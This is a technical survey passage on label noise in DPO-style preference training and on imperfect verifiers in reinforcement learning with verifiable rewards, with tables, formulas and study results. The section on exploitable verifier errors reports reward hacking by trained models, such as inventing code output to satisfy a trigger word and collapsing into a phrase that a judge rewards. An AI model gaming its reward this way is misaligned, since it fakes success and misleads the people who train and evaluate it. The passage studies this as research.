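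Wang and colleagues compared several methods by tuning Llama 3.2 3B on HH and on the Reddit summaries. The win rates are against the model before preference training, with GPT-5 as the judge:

| Method | HH, no added flips | HH, 40% added | Summaries, no added flips | Summaries, 40% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 56.1% |
| cDPO | 85.3% | 70.9% | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| rDPO | 88.0% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 77.3% |
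| Dr. DPO | 88.2% | 81.6% | 86.8% | 82.9% |
| UDPO | 90.8% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 77.2% |

Every method except cDPO clearly improved on DPO when 40% of the labels were flipped. The differences between rDPO, Dr. DPO and UDPO are smaller, and the ranking of these three methods changes with the dataset. The columns without added flips are more relevant to real data because their only label noise came from the annotators. There, the robust methods gained 3 to 5 points on HH and about 14 on the summaries.

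### What the robust methods do to a minority

A win rate from a single judge can't show whether readers with less common preferences now get worse answers, but the formulas suggest that they would. Suppose 70% of people truly prefer answer A, 30% prefer answer B, and nobody votes by mistake. DPO's best gap is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If a developer sets the flip rate to 30%, rDPO and UDPO both treat every vote for B as an error, and the best gap becomes infinite. Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 also has an infinite best gap, and it doesn't use a flip rate. Of the methods in the table, only cDPO moves the model toward indifference, with a best gap of 0.32.

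Wang and colleagues proved that assuming too much noise does no harm, so they advise assuming a rate high enough to cover any plausible noise. The proof assumes that one answer in each pair is always truly better. When people really disagree, assuming a high rate erases more of the minority's preferences.

In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) assume that preferences are inherently uncertain and that more data is unlikely to change that. Their method, DPO-PRO, needs an estimate q of the probability that people prefer the first answer. During training, it moves this probability against the model's current preference by up to √(ρq(1 − q)), where ρ is a setting. With ρ = 0.04, a q of 0.6 can fall to 0.50, which leaves the model almost no reason to favour either answer, while a q of 0.95 can only fall to 0.91. They tested DPO-PRO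 on a general benchmark and on a simulated programme of health calls to mothers, in which the language model writes the rule for deciding whom to call. They report that it handled noisy labels better than DPO and earlier robust variants. The method treats ambiguity sensibly, but where groups disagree, it makes the model indifferent and doesn't give each group the answer it prefers.

Zhang and colleagues change the reward model instead. Their model predicts a range of scores for each answer and is trained on every annotator's label. It was better than standard reward models at distinguishing pairs of answers that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, with an AUROC 0.16 higher. A developer could use it to find prompts where the language model should ask the user what they want. It is the only method here tested on recorded disagreement between people.

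### When more labels help

Collecting more labels per comparison helps most against careless errors. If each annotator is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five is wrong only 5.8% of the time. When two responses are close, more labels give a more accurate estimate of the gap between them, if the developer keeps the individual votes.

When people disagree because their values differ, more labels give a better estimate of how many hold each view. With 1,000 labels, the estimate of a 60% share has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. But more labels can't determine whether the model should serve the majority, adapt to each user or offer both answers.

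If annotators share a bias, more labels make the result worse. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people commonly find longer answers more helpful and prefer fluent answers even when they are wrong. Suppose 60% of annotators choose a fluent wrong answer over a clumsy correct one. A single label is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of five 68%, and a majority of 25 about 85%. The textbook recommends comparing answers of similar length and using fact-checking or expert labels.

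A developer can distinguish careless annotators from annotators with different values by giving several annotators the same few hundred pairs of answers and showing each annotator some of the pairs again later. Careless annotators will change their choices even when one answer is clearly better. Annotators with different values will mostly repeat their own choices but disagree with each other. The test cannot detect a bias that annotators share, because they will agree with each other and with their earlier choices, so someone also has to check a sample of the preferred answers for accuracy.

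## Wrong rewards in reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the answers in the dataset. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers and a verifier marks each one right or wrong. The verifier may be a script that compares the last number of a solution with a reference answer, a test suite that runs the model's code, or another language model. Training makes accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

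In reinforcement learning, a verifier's mistake changes how strongly training reinforces an answer the model has already given, but it doesn't add text for the model to copy. Suppose the dataset wrongly gives 82 as the answer to 12 × 7. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to write 82. Reinforcement learning rewards 82 only if the model writes it. If the model answers 84 every time, every attempt scores zero and the question has no effect on training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment that used the model's own most common answer as the reference. Only 37% of the references were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were, because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong reference.

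### What a verifier's marks are worth

A verifier's true-positive rate is the share of right answers it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. With rates of 0.9 and 0.3, J is 0.6. If accepted answers earn a reward of 1 and rejected ones earn 0, right answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.3, so the rewards still favour right answers. J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often.

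The usual training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model write several answers to the same question. It gives each answer an advantage,

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation,

and makes answers with positive advantages more likely. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing.

In a large group where half the answers are right, a perfect verifier gives right answers an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If the verifier instead accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.49, so the advantages average +0.61 for right answers and −0.61 for wrong ones. The gap shrinks from 2 to 1.22, which is J (0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6) divided by the standard deviation. Training still moves in the right direction, but more slowly.

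Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into an equation for p, the probability that the model answers a question wrongly:

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, p falls toward zero however noisy the verifier is, and if J is negative, p rises toward one. They conclude that noise changes the rate of learning and not its fate. The change in rate can be large, though. Late in training, p falls in proportion to 1/t² if the verifier never rejects a right answer, and only 1/t if it sometimes does. Cutting the remaining error by a factor of 100 then takes 10 times as long in one case and 100 times as long in the other.

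They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B for two epochs on 10,239 Python problems, with eight answers per problem and independent random errors in the marks. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of new problems on its first attempt.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
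| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The boundary at J = 0 is clear. The claim about final performance is untested, since the noisier runs were still behind after two epochs and Rad and colleagues don't claim to know where they would end up.

At J = 0.3, rejecting right answers did less harm than accepting wrong ones. Rad and colleagues say this supports their late-training result, but that result favours the verifier that never rejects a right answer. Conditions at the start of training explain the finding better. When only 12.8% of answers are right, J/σ is 1.56 for a verifier whose only errors are rejecting right answers and 0.68 for one whose only errors are accepting wrong answers. The real difference is smaller, because the first verifier rejects all eight answers in most groups.

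### Errors that affect a whole group

Independent errors are the simplest case. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared them with errors that affect all the answers to a question together. They trained on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset, with 16 answers per problem, and measured the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems. The table gives the best score during training when 10% of the marks were flipped:

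| What they flipped | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| All results for the whole group | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| All results for single answers | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| Single test results | 85.4 | 87.5 |

Many of these scores come from only one or two runs, but the ordering makes sense. Flipping a whole group reverses every advantage in it. When 10% of groups are flipped, the other 90% are unchanged, so the average gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is 0.8 times the clean gap. If 2 of the 16 answers are right, the gap is 2.4 instead of 3.0. Flipping 10% of rewards independently gives the same J of 0.8, but it also raises the standard deviation of the rewards, which reduces the gap to 2.0.

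With whole-group flips, Qwen3 8B scored within about 1 point of clean training at flip rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%. The uncertainty range at 20% was from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The peak score was 8 points lower than with clean training at 40% flips and 30 points lower at 50%. Llama 3.1 8B, tested only at 10%, lost less than a point.

These flips were milder than many real errors because Plesner and colleagues chose them at random again each time a problem came up, so a problem with a flipped reward in one epoch probably had a correct one in the next. A wrong reference answer or a faulty test causes the same error every time. Real errors cluster by question. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight answers to the same question, although the question's difficulty may explain part of it.

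Model families also differ in their tolerance for wrong rewards by more than J can explain. According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. It reached 75.9% without flips. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, where J is 0.4. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, so the typical tolerance may be partly specific to Qwen.

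### Errors that a model can exploit

If a verifier's errors depend on what an answer contains, the model can change the error rate by changing its answers, which it can't do when the errors are random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756.

When the verifier rejected right answers that used a common formula marker, the models stopped using the marker and then caught up with models trained without reward errors. Accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the true one, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, so almost all rewards were equal and learning stalled.

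In another test, the verifier accepted every answer, right or wrong, that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". A model can open with "Certainly" and still solve the problem correctly, but to use "python", the models wrote code and then made up its output.

The collapse contradicts the rule that a positive J is enough. This verifier accepted every right answer, so J could never be negative, and J was close to 1 at the start, when few answers contained "python". But if an ordinary written solution is right 60% of the time, it earns 0.6 on average, while a solution with invented code earns 1 every time, so training shifts toward invented code. Rad and colleagues' equation doesn't account for this because it gives every wrong answer the same chance of acceptance.

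Models also learn to exploit such weaknesses in real verifiers. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with a language-model judge in which 94% of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. But models do not exploit every error. Incomplete unit tests in MBPP raised the training reward without lowering accuracy on new problems, and a trigger word that worked only half the time did not become common in the model's outputs.

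Plesner and colleagues' test with language models as judges also suggests exploitation. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B peaked at 87.1. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4 and then fell to 65.2, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Each result comes from a single run, and the comparison doesn't show what the model exploited.

### Wrong reference answers

In reinforcement learning, a wrong reference answer is the equivalent of a wrong label. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with some or all of the reference answers replaced by the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

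When every reference answer is wrong, correct answers earn no reward and some wrong ones do, so J is negative on any question where the model ever gives the reference answer. Yet a model trained this way did about as well as one that Zhu and Kang rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. It also beat the untrained model when each got one attempt, but not when each got several. It had probably learned to present answers properly. That habit carries over from one question to another, and an equation for a single question doesn't include this effect.

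Training with random numbers as reference answers left accuracy 7 to 28 points below the untrained model's. One likely reason is that GRPO gives a rare reward a large advantage. If only one answer out of 16 matches the reference by luck, its advantage is 3.9, so training strongly reinforces a guess.

Human errors did similar harm. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and found that 372 were wrong. Across five models, training on the original references gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

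### Correcting for a known error rate

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, adapt two ideas from supervised learning. Their backward correction replaces each reward r with

(r − false-positive rate) / J.

If a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the correction gives an accepted answer a reward of 1.17 and a rejected one −0.5. Right answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as with a perfect verifier. Because the correction shifts and stretches all rewards equally, GRPO's own scaling would cancel it, so Cai and colleagues insert the corrected values after that step.

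Their forward correction needs only m, the share of right answers that the verifier rejects. It gives accepted answers a weight of m and rejected ones a weight of m − 1. With m = 0.1 and the same verifier, the average weight is 0 for right answers and −0.6 for wrong ones, so on average training pushes down only the wrong answers. To estimate m, they had a small language model recheck a sample of the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected.

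The forward correction raised the average accuracy of four models over six maths benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points compared with the rule-based checker alone. The gains were much larger with artificial errors that depended on an answer's format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.3% before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training and 31.9% with the correction. The uncorrected model got worse even though J was between 0.35 and 0.75, which is further evidence that a positive J doesn't guarantee learning.

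*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proposes a similar method and estimates the error rates from held-out data. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points on maths problems with real reward models. These corrections depend on a stable error rate. When half the references were wrong, Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction and four other improved algorithms did no better than plain GRPO. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody had tested either correction against errors that the model can exploit.

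Checking the verifier throughout training is safer than relying on its initial error rate. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a correct verifier at every tenth step was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing collapse required one at every second step.

### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of 0, so the model should not have improved. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the study. Shao and colleagues also reported that training on wrong references came within 5% of clean training. Zhu and Kang rechecked those references and found that 16.4% were correct.

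Shao and colleagues think that GRPO's limit on the size of each update favours habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, Qwen improved steadily only with correct rewards. Random and wrong rewards brought small, unstable gains, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. A third group reports gains in other model families too and doubts that the update limit has much effect, so the mechanism is still disputed.

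The random rewards can't have taught the model which answers were right, but they may have made it use abilities, formats or memories from pretraining more often. An experiment that reports tolerance to wrong rewards therefore needs runs with random and format-only rewards for comparison, and test problems newer than the model.

### Comparison with supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning should tolerate errors better than supervised fine-tuning when the dataset's wrong answers are ones the model would rarely give. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on all of them, while a verifier mostly rejects the model's attempts on those questions. Reinforcement learning should tolerate errors less well when the model can learn to trigger the verifier's mistakes. The noise rate of a fixed dataset stays the same throughout training, but the verifier's false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 in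 Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

It is unclear from published results whether reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning is more robust to wrong labels. Qwen3 8B lost about 2 points under reinforcement learning with 30% of groups flipped, but fine-tuned BERT also lost only 2 points on news topics with 40% random label errors and early stopping. Llama 3.1 8B got worse on most question sets after fine-tuning on 30% wrong answers, but also collapsed under reinforcement learning with 30% flips. The tasks and errors differ in every case, and Gupta and Joshi's survey reports no experiment that trains one model both ways on the same errors.

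An experiment comparing the effects of wrong references on supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would be simple to design. Researchers could take a set of maths problems in which 20% of the reference answers are wrong and fine-tune one copy of a model on written solutions that end in those answers. They could train another copy with GRPO on the same references, then compare each copy with one trained the same way on correct references. The wrong references should include both random numbers, which the model would rarely produce, and the model's own common mistakes.
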